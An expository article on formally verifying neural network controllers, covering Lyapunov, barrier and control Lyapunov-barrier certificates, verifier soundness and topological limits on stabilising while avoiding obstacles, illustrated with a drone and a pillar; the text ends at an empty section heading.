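# Verifying stability and obstacle avoidance for neural network controllers in continuous-state systems

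## Neural network controllers and the kinds of evidence about them

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system and sets the system's control inputs, usually many times a second. Engineers build such controllers for drones, cars, robot arms and power systems. They usually want the system to settle at a target without ever entering a forbidden region on the way.

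Take a drone that must fly to a point on the far side of a pillar and hover there. Its *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, fixes its future motion. A full quadrotor model usually needs twelve: position, orientation, and the rates of change of both. Two will do here, the drone's position x = (x₁, x₂) at a fixed height, in metres from the target. The *input* u is whatever the controller sets, in this case a velocity. The *plant* is the physical system itself, and a function f describes its motion: dx/dt = f(x, u). For a drone that obeys velocity commands instantly, f(x, u) = u. A *feedback controller* π turns the current state into an input, u = π(x). Plant and controller together make up the *closed loop*:

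dx/dt = f(x, π(x))

The right-hand side now depends only on the state. If f and π have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, exactly one path x(t), called a *trajectory* or run, starts from each state. An *equilibrium* is a state x* where the motion stops, meaning that f(x*, π(x*)) = 0. The drone's target must be an equilibrium for the drone to hover there.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

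Many of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, replaces negative results with zero, and repeats this over several layers. The simplest sensible controller for the drone, u = −x, is such a network. For each coordinate,

−x = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At x = 3 the two terms are −3 and 0, and at x = −3 they are 0 and 3. The drone therefore needs four hidden units, two per coordinate, and the match is exact. Larger ReLU networks are also linear wherever no unit switches on or off, and neighbouring linear pieces join without a jump.

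With this controller the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, and every run is a straight flight to the target, x(t) = x(0)e^(−t). For a realistic network nobody can write the solution down like this, so the useful argument is one that avoids solving the equation. Let V(x) = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance to the target. By the chain rule, V changes along a run at the rate

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)),

which control theorists call the *Lie derivative* of V along the closed loop. Here it equals 2x · (−x) = −2V(x), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The distance shrinks along every run, and one line of algebra has covered infinitely many starting points. A function that does this job is a certificate, and this particular kind is a Lyapunov function.

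The same line also shows that a drone starting close enough to the target avoids the pillar. Suppose the pillar has a radius of half a metre and is centred at (2, 0), two metres from the target. Its nearest edge is 1.5 metres from the target. Since V never rises, a drone that starts within 1.4 metres of the target stays within 1.4 metres and never touches the pillar. A set is *forward invariant* if no run leaves it once inside. Most proofs of avoidance work by finding a forward invariant set that contains the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that every Lyapunov function provides a family of these sets, one for each level of V.

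A drone that starts at (4, 0), however, flies straight toward the target and hits the pillar after about half a second. The proof that it converges was correct for the equation, but the equation doesn't include the pillar. A controller can have either stability or obstacle avoidance without the other.

### Why tests and low training losses leave gaps

Random test flights would quickly expose this fault, because the pillar blocks about one in twelve directions from the target. A trained network can have much smaller faults in less obvious places.

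The drone's possible positions form a continuum, so no set of tests can cover them all. Model checking, the standard technique for exhaustively verifying software, mostly handles systems with countable states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) gives uncountable state spaces as one reason model-checking tools do not generally carry over to physical systems. Testing a grid of points instead quickly becomes impractical, because the number of points grows exponentially with dimension. With 100 values per coordinate, two coordinates make 10,000 points and six make 10¹². At a million checks a second, the six-dimensional grid takes about twelve days, and the grid for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor takes about 32 billion years.

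Checking a condition at every grid point doesn't establish that it holds between them, unless there is a limit on how fast the tested quantity can change. If the quantity changes by at most L per metre, and the condition holds at a grid point with a margin of L·τ, then it holds everywhere within τ metres of that point. Dawson and colleagues list this among the common ways to verify a certificate, but note that it assumes the worst possible variation between points and that the number of grid points still grows exponentially with dimension.

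Training has the same weakness. To learn a certificate, one writes each required property as an inequality c(x) ≤ 0, draws N sample states, and adjusts the network to reduce the average violation

(1/N) Σ max(c(xⱼ), 0).

A loss of zero shows only that the inequality holds at the N samples. The function c(x) = sin²(10πx) − 0.01 satisfies the inequality at every multiple of 0.1, so samples taken there give zero loss, yet it violates the inequality on about 94% of the line. Trained networks rarely oscillate like that, and their violations tend to be rarer and harder to find. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, report that a freshly trained safety certificate usually has many violating states, and that these become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces. Even one violating state makes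 the proof fail. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that failure can also occur because the chosen network is too limited to represent any valid certificate.

Some methods are exceptions because they change what the loss measures. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states, so that the loss can be used to prove the certificate valid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) restricts the certificate to monotone networks and designs a loss that reaches exactly zero only when the safety conditions hold. Both guarantees come from these special constructions, and a small loss in ordinary training does not provide one.

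### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, which can be an infinite family of plants and controllers. Under Lyapunov's theorem, for example, an equilibrium is stable if there is a function with the right properties. Applying such a theorem to a particular network requires showing that the network, with its specific weights, satisfies the assumptions at every state. Nobody does this by hand except for toy examples like the one above.

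Computer-checked proofs fill that gap for one controller at a time. A *verifier* takes an inequality and a region and tries to prove that the inequality holds at every state in the region. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, returns verified, falsified or unknown, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. Neither property is enough on its own, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete.

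Ordinary testing is complete in this sense. Szász and colleagues note that a search that answers "true" whenever it finds no violation will always answer "true" when none exists. But testing is not sound, and soundness is the property that matters for safety. *Hyperlyve* (2026) offers both properties for Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks. Many other tools are sound but not complete, so they sometimes answer "unknown".

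Even when a verification method is sound on paper, errors in its code can produce wrong results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case and solved 3,164 instances; NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such cases. Some of these cases are unsupported claims of a violation, which are much less dangerous than false proofs, but the tally does not separate the two. A "verified" result is still strong evidence about a controller, though not certainty. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

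What the verifier checked also matters. One benchmark in the same competition uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. The verifier checks whether inputs in a given range produce acceptable advisories. A positive result applies only to the network, because the check leaves out the aircraft's motion. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, notes that tools of this kind cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time. The competition's cersyve benchmark does include the system's motion. Each of its nine control tasks, with two to six state dimensions, combines the controller, plant model and certificate into a single network, and the verifier must check the safety conditions over the whole bounded state space.

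Where exhaustive checking takes too much computation, random sampling can still support a probability bound. Suppose 10,000 states, drawn at random after training has finished, all satisfy the certificate's conditions. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the conditions fail on at most about 0.07% of the sampled region. The bound does not show where any failures lie, and a small patch of bad states directly in front of the pillar is worse than a large one in an empty corner. For plants with random disturbances, there is also a separate probability that a given run fails.

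A run-time filter corrects the network's output during operation without proving anything about the network itself. At each instant, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the network's output that still satisfies a safety condition. Any guarantee applies to the filtered system and holds only while the safety condition is valid and some allowed input satisfies it. Dawson and colleagues warn that the filter can also cause deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. If the safety condition comes from a learned and unverified function, the filter's guarantee is also in doubt. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this case with a monitor that detects possible violations during operation and intervenes.

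Simulation is the easiest evidence to collect in bulk. A single simulated crash refutes the claim that the simulated system is safe. A thousand simulated flights without a crash give an estimate of how often failures occur under the conditions tested, but they do not prove that the next flight will be safe. Convergence is even harder to establish by simulation, because it is a claim about unlimited time and each simulation covers only a finite time.

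Hardware trials are usually the scarcest kind of evidence, and the only kind that involves the physical system being controlled. Dawson and colleagues describe a wheeled robot that steers by laser range measurements, with certificates learned in a single randomly generated environment. In the laboratory, the robot drove through an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles and went around a new one that someone threw in front of it partway through. The trial shows that the method can work with real sensors and motors, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

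### Every proof concerns a model

The proofs above are about f, a set of equations that somebody wrote down or fitted to data. If a steady wind d acts on the small drone, its equation becomes dx/dt = −x + d, and the Lie derivative of V becomes −2|x|² + 2x·d. This is sure to be negative only when the drone is farther than |d| from the target. In a wind of 0.1 metres per second, the drone comes to rest 10 centimetres off target. The earlier proof is correct, but only for a drone in still air. A better theorem includes the wind and proves that the drone ends up within |d| of the target for any wind below a stated limit. Such robust versions exist for both stability and avoidance, but their guarantees apply only while the real disturbance stays within the stated limit.

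Wind is simple compared with other things that can degrade a controller between simulation and hardware. Dawson and colleagues list errors in the estimated state, control delays, unmodelled dynamics and motor limits. Abate adds that a model's parameters are often known only imprecisely, though more data can reduce that kind of uncertainty. For plants without known equations, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first identifies the dynamics from recorded data, then searches for a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The proof needs a bound on the identification error before it can apply to the plant. In LSNC-ReLU, another benchmark in the verifier competition, the designers kept the problem simple for the tools by replacing the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A "verified" result on this benchmark therefore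 applies to an approximation of the quadrotor model, which is itself an approximation of the aircraft.

Verifiers usually analyse a model of the controller that computes with exact real numbers, while the onboard chip rounds. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build image classifiers whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the operations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this. Building such a network takes deliberate sabotage. For a controller that has not been sabotaged, a proof still holds despite rounding if its margin is larger than the rounding error.

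### How the methods developed

In the 1890s Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea of proving stability with a decreasing, energy-like function. For most of the following century, engineers had to guess such functions for nonlinear systems. In the 2000s Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced barrier certificates, which prove avoidance as Lyapunov functions prove stability. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) still cites their framework. Optimisation methods could by then find certificates automatically, but only for systems with polynomial equations and few dimensions. Prokhorov had proposed using a neural network in 1994, and by 2008 Noroozi and colleagues had a working example in two and three dimensions. The idea took hold only around 2018, when Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to certify a given controller for a simulated pendulum. A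 year later Chang, Roohi and Gao trained controller and certificate together, using a solver to find violations and feeding them back into training. The survey by Dawson and colleagues is the standard account of that period. Recent work still pairs a fallible proposer with a checker that must be correct. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a large language model as the proposer and a solver or the proof-checking language Lean as the checker.

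## Defining stability with avoidance, and the certificates that prove it

"Settles at its target and hits nothing" can mean several things, and proving one does not prove the others. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) distinguish seven specifications and, for each, give conditions on functions of the state that are enough to prove it. Each specification is a claim about the runs of one closed loop with a fixed controller. An engineer describes the task with up to four sets of states: the initial set I, the unsafe set U, the goal set G, and a final set F that contains the goal and no unsafe state.

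### Seven specifications

| Specification | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | ∃I ∀x(0) ∈ I: x(t) → x* | Runs from some patch of starting states converge to the equilibrium. |
| Region of attraction | ∀x(0) ∈ I: x(t) → x* | Runs from a prescribed initial set converge. |
| Safety | ∀x(0) ∈ I, ∀t ≥ 0: x(t) ∉ U | No run from I ever enters the unsafe set. |
| Stable while avoid (SWA) | ∀x(0) ∈ I: x(t) → x*, and x(t) ∉ U for all t ≥ 0 | Every run from I converges and never enters the unsafe set. |
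| Reach while avoid (RWA) | ∀x(0) ∈ I ∃T < ∞: x(T) ∈ G, and x(t) ∉ U for t ≤ T | Every run enters the goal in finite time and is safe until then. |
| Reach-and-stay while avoid | ∃G ⊂ F for which RWA holds, and x(t) ∈ F for all t ≥ T | As RWA, and from time T on the run stays in F. Only F is prescribed. |
| Reach-avoid-remain | As above, for a prescribed G ⊂ F | The engineer prescribes both the goal and the final set. |

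Edwards and colleagues define convergence as the existence of a time T, possibly infinite, from which the run stays at x*. T must be allowed to be infinite because two different runs can never meet when f and π have no infinitely steep slopes. Staying at x* forever is itself a run, so no other run can reach x* in finite time. For example, the drone with u = −x halves its distance to the target every 0.69 seconds but never reaches it. The reach specifications require a finite T, so their goal has to be a region rather than a point. A drone that starts 2.5 metres away comes within 10 centimetres of the target after ln 25 ≈ 3.2 seconds.

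Convergence alone is also a little weaker than textbook asymptotic stability, which further requires that runs starting close to x* stay close. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes both requirements in its version of SWA and cites a classic example by Vinograd in which runs converge, but some that start very near the equilibrium first swing far away from it. A Lyapunov function rules this out, as the proof below shows.

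RWA is the easiest specification to overestimate, because a run can satisfy it and still hit an obstacle after reaching the goal. Suppose a faulty controller flies the drone at a constant 1 metre per second in the x₁ direction. The goal is a disc of radius 0.5 around the origin, and the pillar, also of radius 0.5, stands at (2, 0). From (−2, 0), the drone enters the goal after 1.5 seconds, leaves it after 2.5 and hits the pillar after 3.5. This run satisfies RWA with T = 1.5. That may be enough for a task that ends on arrival, such as docking, but it isn't enough for a drone that has to hover.

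The two specifications with a final set rule out that crash, because the run must stay in F from time T on and F contains no unsafe state. They differ in how G is chosen. In reach-and-stay while avoid, G can be any suitable set inside F and is found as part of the proof. A run may enter and leave F a few times before it settles there. In reach-avoid-remain, the engineer chooses both sets. For example, a drone may have to come within 10 centimetres of a sensor (G) and afterwards stay within 50 (F).

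### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Write V̇ for the Lie derivative of V along the closed loop. A continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function on a region D, with x* in its interior, if

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D,
- V̇(x) < 0 at every other state in D.

To see why these conditions prove stability, suppose D is closed and bounded. V is positive on the boundary of D, so it has a smallest value m > 0 there. Let β be between 0 and m, and let Ω be the set of states in D with V ≤ β.

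*Runs cannot leave Ω.* To leave D, a run from Ω would have to reach the boundary, where V is at least m. But V starts at or below β and only falls while the run is in D.

*Runs in Ω converge.* Along a run, V decreases but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit ℓ ≥ 0. If ℓ were positive, the run would stay forever in the part of Ω where V ≥ ℓ. This set is closed and bounded and does not contain x*, so V̇ has a negative maximum −γ on it. V would then fall by at least γ every second and drop below zero after β/γ seconds, which is impossible. So ℓ = 0, and since V is zero only at x*, the run converges to x*.

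The same argument works for every smaller β. So for any chosen distance, runs that start close enough to x* stay within that distance of it, which rules out the Vinograd problem.

This proof yields some region of attraction, possibly a tiny one, but an engineer usually has a particular initial set I in mind. Edwards and colleagues therefore define a region-of-attraction certificate as a Lyapunov function V with a level β such that the set {V ≤ β} contains I and the three conditions hold throughout the set. The set must also be bounded and lie inside the region where the conditions have been checked. The two steps above then apply to every run from I.

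It is tempting to skip the sublevel set and claim convergence from the whole checked region. That is a mistake, because runs may leave the region. Consider a cart on a damped spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂

The function V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is positive away from the origin and satisfies V̇ = −V. Suppose a verifier confirms the conditions on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A cart that starts at the corner (1, 1) is moving right, so it leaves the square immediately and reaches x₁ ≈ 1.28 before turning back. If the real spring breaks at x₁ = 1.1, the cart never comes back, even though every check inside the square was correct. The guarantee should therefore cover only the states with V < 0.75, where 0.75 is the lowest value of V on the edge of the square. These states fill about two thirds of the square.

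Work on neural Lyapunov functions treats this as a separate condition to verify. In *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024), the solver checks that the learned function exceeds the chosen level everywhere on the boundary of the region. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) proves that this is enough, because a run would have to cross the edge of the sublevel set before leaving the region, and V would have to rise for it to cross. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) instead uses the part of a sublevel set that lies inside a chosen box. The sublevel set may extend outside the box, so the verifier must also check that runs do not leave through the box's sides.

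When a controller acts in discrete time steps, a run can jump over the boundary of D without landing on it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this with a larger region that contains every state reachable in one step from D. If V is above the chosen level everywhere in the part of this region outside D, no step from the sublevel set can leave D, because V falls at every step.

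A solver that works with a numerical tolerance cannot confirm that V̇ is negative near the equilibrium x*, because V̇ is zero at x* and nearly zero around it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) therefore leaves out a small sublevel set V ≤ c₁ and verifies the decrease only where V lies between c₁ and c₂. Runs from the larger set then enter the smaller one in finite time and stay there. This is a reach-and-stay guarantee rather than convergence, but it is enough for a drone that only needs to hover within a millimetre of its target. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) covers the region near the equilibrium with a second, quadratic Lyapunov function, which proves convergence once a run arrives there.

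### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety and says nothing about where runs end up. It is a continuously differentiable function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set I,
- B(x) > 0 on the unsafe set U,
- Ḃ(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Suppose a run from I did enter U. B would start at or below zero and end above it. Since B changes continuously along the run, there would be a last moment before it first became positive, and at that moment B = 0. But there Ḃ < 0, so B would be negative immediately afterwards, which contradicts its becoming positive. The set {B ≤ 0} is therefore forward invariant, and it contains I and no unsafe state. Edwards and colleagues reach the same conclusion through Nagumo's theorem, a result from the 1940s about when a set is invariant. (Their appendix misprints the set as Ḃ ≤ 0.)

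Making the inequality strict avoids a further assumption about the gradient of B. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states Nagumo's condition with "at most zero" in place of "below zero", and therefore has to assume that the gradient of the function does not vanish on the boundary. Without that assumption, the weaker condition can fail to keep the system out of the region where B is positive. For example, if a point moves along a line with dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, then Ḃ = 3x² is zero at x = 0, where B = 0. The weaker inequality holds there, but the point still crosses into the region where B is positive. Requiring Ḃ < 0 excludes this example, since a vanishing gradient always gives Ḃ = 0.

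Away from the surface B = 0, the barrier function may either rise or fall, but a Lyapunov function must fall everywhere in the checked region except at x*. The two kinds of function can therefore have very different shapes.

### The drone and the pillar

The drone with u = −x and the pillar of radius 0.5 at (2, 0) illustrate what each certificate can prove. V is again the squared distance to the target, x₁² + x₂².

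V is at least 2.25 on the pillar, so V alone is enough to show that any trajectory starting where V ≤ 1 avoids it. A trajectory starting at (3, 0) also converges but passes through the pillar on the way, so a region of attraction can contain unsafe starting points.

Now let the drone start anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 2). All these flights are straight lines to the target and miss the pillar comfortably. V cannot prove it, though. The farthest start is (0, 2.5), where V = 6.25, so any sublevel set that contains the whole initial disc also contains the pillar's near side. The function B = x₁ − 1 settles the matter:

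- On the initial disc x₁ is at most 0.5, so B ≤ −0.5.
- On the pillar x₁ is at least 1.5, so B ≥ 0.5.
- On the line x₁ = 1, where B = 0, the rate is Ḃ = −x₁ = −1.

The drone never crosses that line from left to right. V with β = 6.25 proves convergence from the same initial disc, so the two results together establish SWA. Edwards and colleagues certify SWA the same way, with a region-of-attraction certificate and a barrier certificate for the same closed loop. V also shows that runs from I never leave the disc {V ≤ 6.25}, so the conditions on B only have to hold inside it.

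In this example, a single function can prove both convergence and avoidance, so the failure above was specific to V. The function W = 4x₁² + x₂² is another Lyapunov function for the same closed loop, with Ẇ = −2W. It is at most 6.25 on the initial disc and at least 9 on the pillar, so the sublevel set W ≤ 7 contains the disc, excludes the pillar, and certifies both properties.

Suppose the drone may instead start at (3, 2) or (3, −2), beyond the pillar and on either side of it. Both flights miss the pillar by more than half a metre, but no quadratic Lyapunov function can prove that they are safe. The sublevel sets of such a function are ellipses centred on the target, and any of these ellipses that contains both starts also contains the triangle between them and the target, which includes the pillar's centre. The quadratic barrier B = x₁² − 3x₂² − 1 does prove safety. It equals −4 at both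 starts, is at least 1.25 on the pillar, and falls at rate 2 wherever it is zero. B can be negative far from the target and, unlike a Lyapunov function, need not have its minimum there. Meng and colleagues prove that a single function certifying both stability and safety exists whenever the specification holds, so one exists for this task, but it has to be more complicated than a quadratic Lyapunov function or B.

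Edwards and colleagues keep the functions separate for the same practical reason, that separate functions are easier to find and reuse. This is no less rigorous, because once the controller is fixed, V and B are used to prove properties of the same runs, and if both proofs are valid, both properties hold.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

For RWA a single function is enough. Let S be a closed and bounded safe set, with everything outside S unsafe, and let I and G lie in its interior. A continuously differentiable V is an RWA certificate if, for some γ > 0,

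- V(x) ≤ 0 on I,
- V(x) > 0 on the boundary of S,
- V̇(x) ≤ −γ at every state in S where V(x) ≤ 0, except in G.

The proof resembles the Lyapunov one but also bounds the arrival time. A run from I starts with V ≤ 0. Until it reaches the goal G, V falls by at least γ per second, so the run cannot reach the boundary of S, where V is positive. Because S is closed and bounded, V has a minimum on S and cannot keep falling at this rate forever, so the run must enter G. If V starts at v₀ and is never below v₁ in S outside G, the run reaches G within (v₀ − v₁)/γ seconds.

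For the drone that starts around (0, 2), let S be the disc of radius 4 around the target with the pillar removed, and let G be the disc of radius 0.5 around the target. The function 4x₁² + x₂² − 7 satisfies all three conditions with γ = 0.5. It is at most −0.75 at the start and at least −6.75 outside G, so the drone reaches G within 12 seconds. The slowest flight takes 1.6 seconds. Such time bounds are valid but often very loose, because they assume that the function always decreases at the slowest allowed rate.

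The decrease condition does not apply inside the goal set, so V may rise there and a run may leave, as the constant-speed drone did. Reach-and-stay while avoid fixes this by adding a lower level β < 0. The function must be above β on the boundary of F and keep falling at rate γ inside F until it reaches β. Runs then enter, in finite time, the part of F where V ≤ β, and cannot leave it. The drone's function above also passes this test with β = −6.9 and γ = 0.2 when F is the disc of radius 0.5. The resulting goal set is the small ellipse 4x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.1. For reach-avoid-remain, Edwards and colleagues return to using two functions. An RWA certificate ensures that the run reaches the prescribed G, and a barrier certificate ensures that it then stays in F. The barrier certificate has G as its initial set and the boundary of F as its unsafe set.

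In discrete time, the decrease per second becomes a decrease per step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses two levels, α > β. V is at most β on the initial set and at least α on the unsafe set, and it drops by at least ε > 0 at every step that starts outside the goal from a state where V ≤ β. Provided V has a lower bound, the run must reach the goal, and it can't jump into the unsafe set on the way. The task, as the paper defines it, requires avoidance for all time, but the conditions on V don't restrict steps that start inside the goal, so on their own they guarantee avoidance only until the run reaches the goal.

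All these certificates are sufficient conditions. Edwards and colleagues stress that failing to find one does not establish whether the system is safe. Their tool, Fossil, searches for a controller and a certificate together and checks the result with a sound solver.

### Control Lyapunov and control barrier functions

Much of the literature works with functions that have nearly the same names and a different meaning. A *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) is a function V, zero at x* and positive elsewhere, such that for every other state x some allowed input u makes it decrease:

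∇V(x) · f(x, u) < 0

A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function h that is nonnegative exactly on a safe set C, such that for every state in C some allowed input satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, the simplest being α(h) = h. With that choice, if the controller always picks an input that meets the condition, dh/dt ≥ −h, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t). The system may approach the edge of C ever more slowly, but it never crosses it. Ames and colleagues prove the general version for any controller that satisfies the inequality and has no infinitely steep slopes, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary of C. If the condition also holds somewhat outside C, it drives the system back after a disturbance pushes it out. Setting B = −h converts the CBF sign convention to that of barrier certificates.

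A certificate for a fixed closed loop requires the inequality to hold at every state for the input the network actually chooses, whereas a CLF or CBF requires only that a suitable input exists at every state. For the drone, V = |x|² is a CLF because u = −x makes it decrease. It remains one even if the installed controller is u = x, which flies the drone away from its target. A Lyapunov function for a closed loop is always a CLF too, because the network's own output is a suitable input. Papers do not always keep the terms separate. Mandal and colleagues, for instance, certify a fixed network but call its Lyapunov function a "control Lyapunov function".

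Whether a suitable input exists also depends on which inputs the motors allow. With a steady wind d and a top speed ū, the drone decreases V fastest by flying straight at the target at full speed, and V then changes at the rate 2x · d − 2ū|x|. This rate is negative at every x other than the target exactly when ū > |d|, so V is a CLF only if the drone's top speed exceeds the wind speed. Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, uses this kind of calculation to remove the input from the condition, so a solver only has to search over states. Edwards and colleagues avoid the question of whether an input exists by proposing a controller first, because they expect conditions of the form "for every state there is an input" to scale poorly with their solvers.

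A CLF and a CBF can conflict, unlike two certificates for one closed loop, because each guarantees only that some suitable input exists. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, call the two *compatible* if at every safe state a single input satisfies both inequalities. Take V = |x|² for the drone and h = |x − c|² − 0.25, where c = (2, 0) is the pillar's centre. Each is valid on its own. Now put the drone at (2.5, 0), touching the pillar on the side away from the target. No input satisfies both inequalities there, because the drone has to move left (u₁ < 0) to make V decrease but must not move left (u₁ ≥ 0) if h is to stay nonnegative. Mestres and Cortés show that choosing other functions doesn't remove the conflict, because no strictly compatible pair covers everything outside a bounded obstacle.

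At such a state, a controller cannot meet both the stability and safety requirements. Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, note that designers typically turn stability into a soft constraint. Designers who do this can still prove safety, but not SWA.

### Merging the two into one function

Other researchers prefer a single *control Lyapunov-barrier function* (CLBF), which replaces the pair's two inequalities with one. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) defines it as a CLF W whose sublevel set W ≤ 1 is exactly the safe set. An input that makes W decrease then moves the system toward the target and keeps it safe. When the inputs are unlimited, an explicit formula by Sontag turns such a function into a controller that solves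 no optimisation problem during operation. Liu uses related formulas for limited inputs.

Liu also shows how to build W from a compatible pair on a bounded safe set. Liu describes the safe set by a function H that is at most 1 inside it and equals 1 on its boundary.

1. Find a thin band inside the boundary, 1 − ε ≤ H ≤ 1, in which at every state a single input makes both V and H decrease.
2. Scale V down until it is at most 1 − ε on the whole safe set. In the band, V is then no larger than H.
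3. Set W = (1 − b)V + bH, where the weight b rises smoothly from 0 at the inner edge of the band to 1 at the boundary.

Deep inside the safe set W is just V, and on the boundary it equals H, which is 1. In between, write b′ for the slope of b as a function of H. The gradient of W is

(1 − b)∇V + (b + b′(H − V))∇H

Neither coefficient is negative, because b never decreases as H increases and H ≥ V in the band. An input that lowers both V and H therefore lowers W. The construction requires such an input at every point on the boundary, but none exists on the far side of the pillar.

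In *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, Wang and Krstić (2026) consider all merged functions W = F(V, h) that rise with V and do not rise with h. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of W is ∇V − κ∇h, where κ ≥ 0 sets the weight of avoidance relative to progress. Because κ depends only on V and h, the same weight has to work at all states with the same V and h, even those on opposite sides of an obstacle. They also require W to grow without limit toward the edge of the safe set. They prove that W fails to do so if κ grows too slowly there, for example like 1/√h, even when W decreases everywhere it should. This result does not rule out growth like 1/h.

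Merging also reduces flexibility. Ames and colleagues object that a Lyapunov-like function makes all its sublevel sets invariant, although safety only requires the system to stay in the largest one. A drone under such a certificate cannot move to a state with a higher W, even far from any obstacle. A separate CBF lets it back up, circle or wait anywhere inside the safe set, as long as it slows down near the edge.

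## What theory rules out when a system must settle and avoid obstacles

Changing V and h cannot remove the conflict behind the pillar, because the conflict comes from the shape of the space the drone flies in. No continuous controller, neural or not, can bring the drone to its target from every collision-free position.

### Why a hole in the space leaves some starts behind

Suppose a continuous controller could steer a drone from every starting point to a stable target without hitting the pillar, with exactly one run from each start. Now suppose drones set off at the same time from every point of a ring around the pillar. Over any limited time, runs that start close enough together stay close together, so the ring can bend and stretch but never breaks. After long enough, every drone is within a few centimetres of the target and stays there, so the whole ring fits inside a small disc well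 away from the pillar. The ring no longer surrounds the pillar, even though it never broke or touched it, which is impossible in a plane.

*Stability and stabilization* credits Milnor with the general theorem that a smooth, reversible deformation can turn the region of attraction of any asymptotically stable equilibrium into the whole of Euclidean space. A plane with a disc removed cannot be deformed this way, so no continuous controller can bring the system to such an equilibrium from every state outside a disc-shaped obstacle while avoiding the obstacle. ReLU networks are continuous, so adding layers or training longer cannot remove this limit. In three dimensions, a loop around a ball-shaped obstacle can slide off it, but a closed surface around the ball cannot, so the argument uses the surface instead.

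The same exposition describes a dog that must go around an obstacle to reach a cat. Somewhere the dog has to choose abruptly between left and right. The same argument applies to a drone that starts on the line segment behind the pillar from (3.5, 2) to (3.5, −2). From one end the drone passes the pillar on the north side, and from the other end it passes on the south side. A small enough change in the starting point never changes the side, so these two groups of starting points cannot cover the whole segment, and from at least one point between them the drone passes on neither side. If the controller treats north and south alike, one such point is (3.5, 0), directly behind the pillar.

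Such a controller also creates a place to get stuck. Suppose the drone flies in a round room with k pillars, its velocity points into the free space everywhere along the wall and the pillars, and its equilibria are isolated. The *index* of an equilibrium is the number of full turns the velocity arrow makes as one walks once around it. A stable target has index 1. A saddle, which attracts trajectories along one direction and repels them along another, has index −1. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the indices add up to the room's *Euler characteristic*, a number that depends only on its shape and equals 1 − k here. The target contributes 1, so the other equilibria must add up to −k. With even one pillar, there is therefore at least one other point where the drone can stop forever. Mestres and Cortés attribute the unwanted equilibria that safety filters create to the same obstruction.

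Staying safe is a weaker requirement than staying safe and settling. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) shows that a continuous controller must have an equilibrium in any bounded safe set that it keeps invariant, unless the set's Euler characteristic is zero. A room with one pillar has Euler characteristic zero, and a drone can stay safe there by circling the pillar forever.

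### Convergence from almost every start

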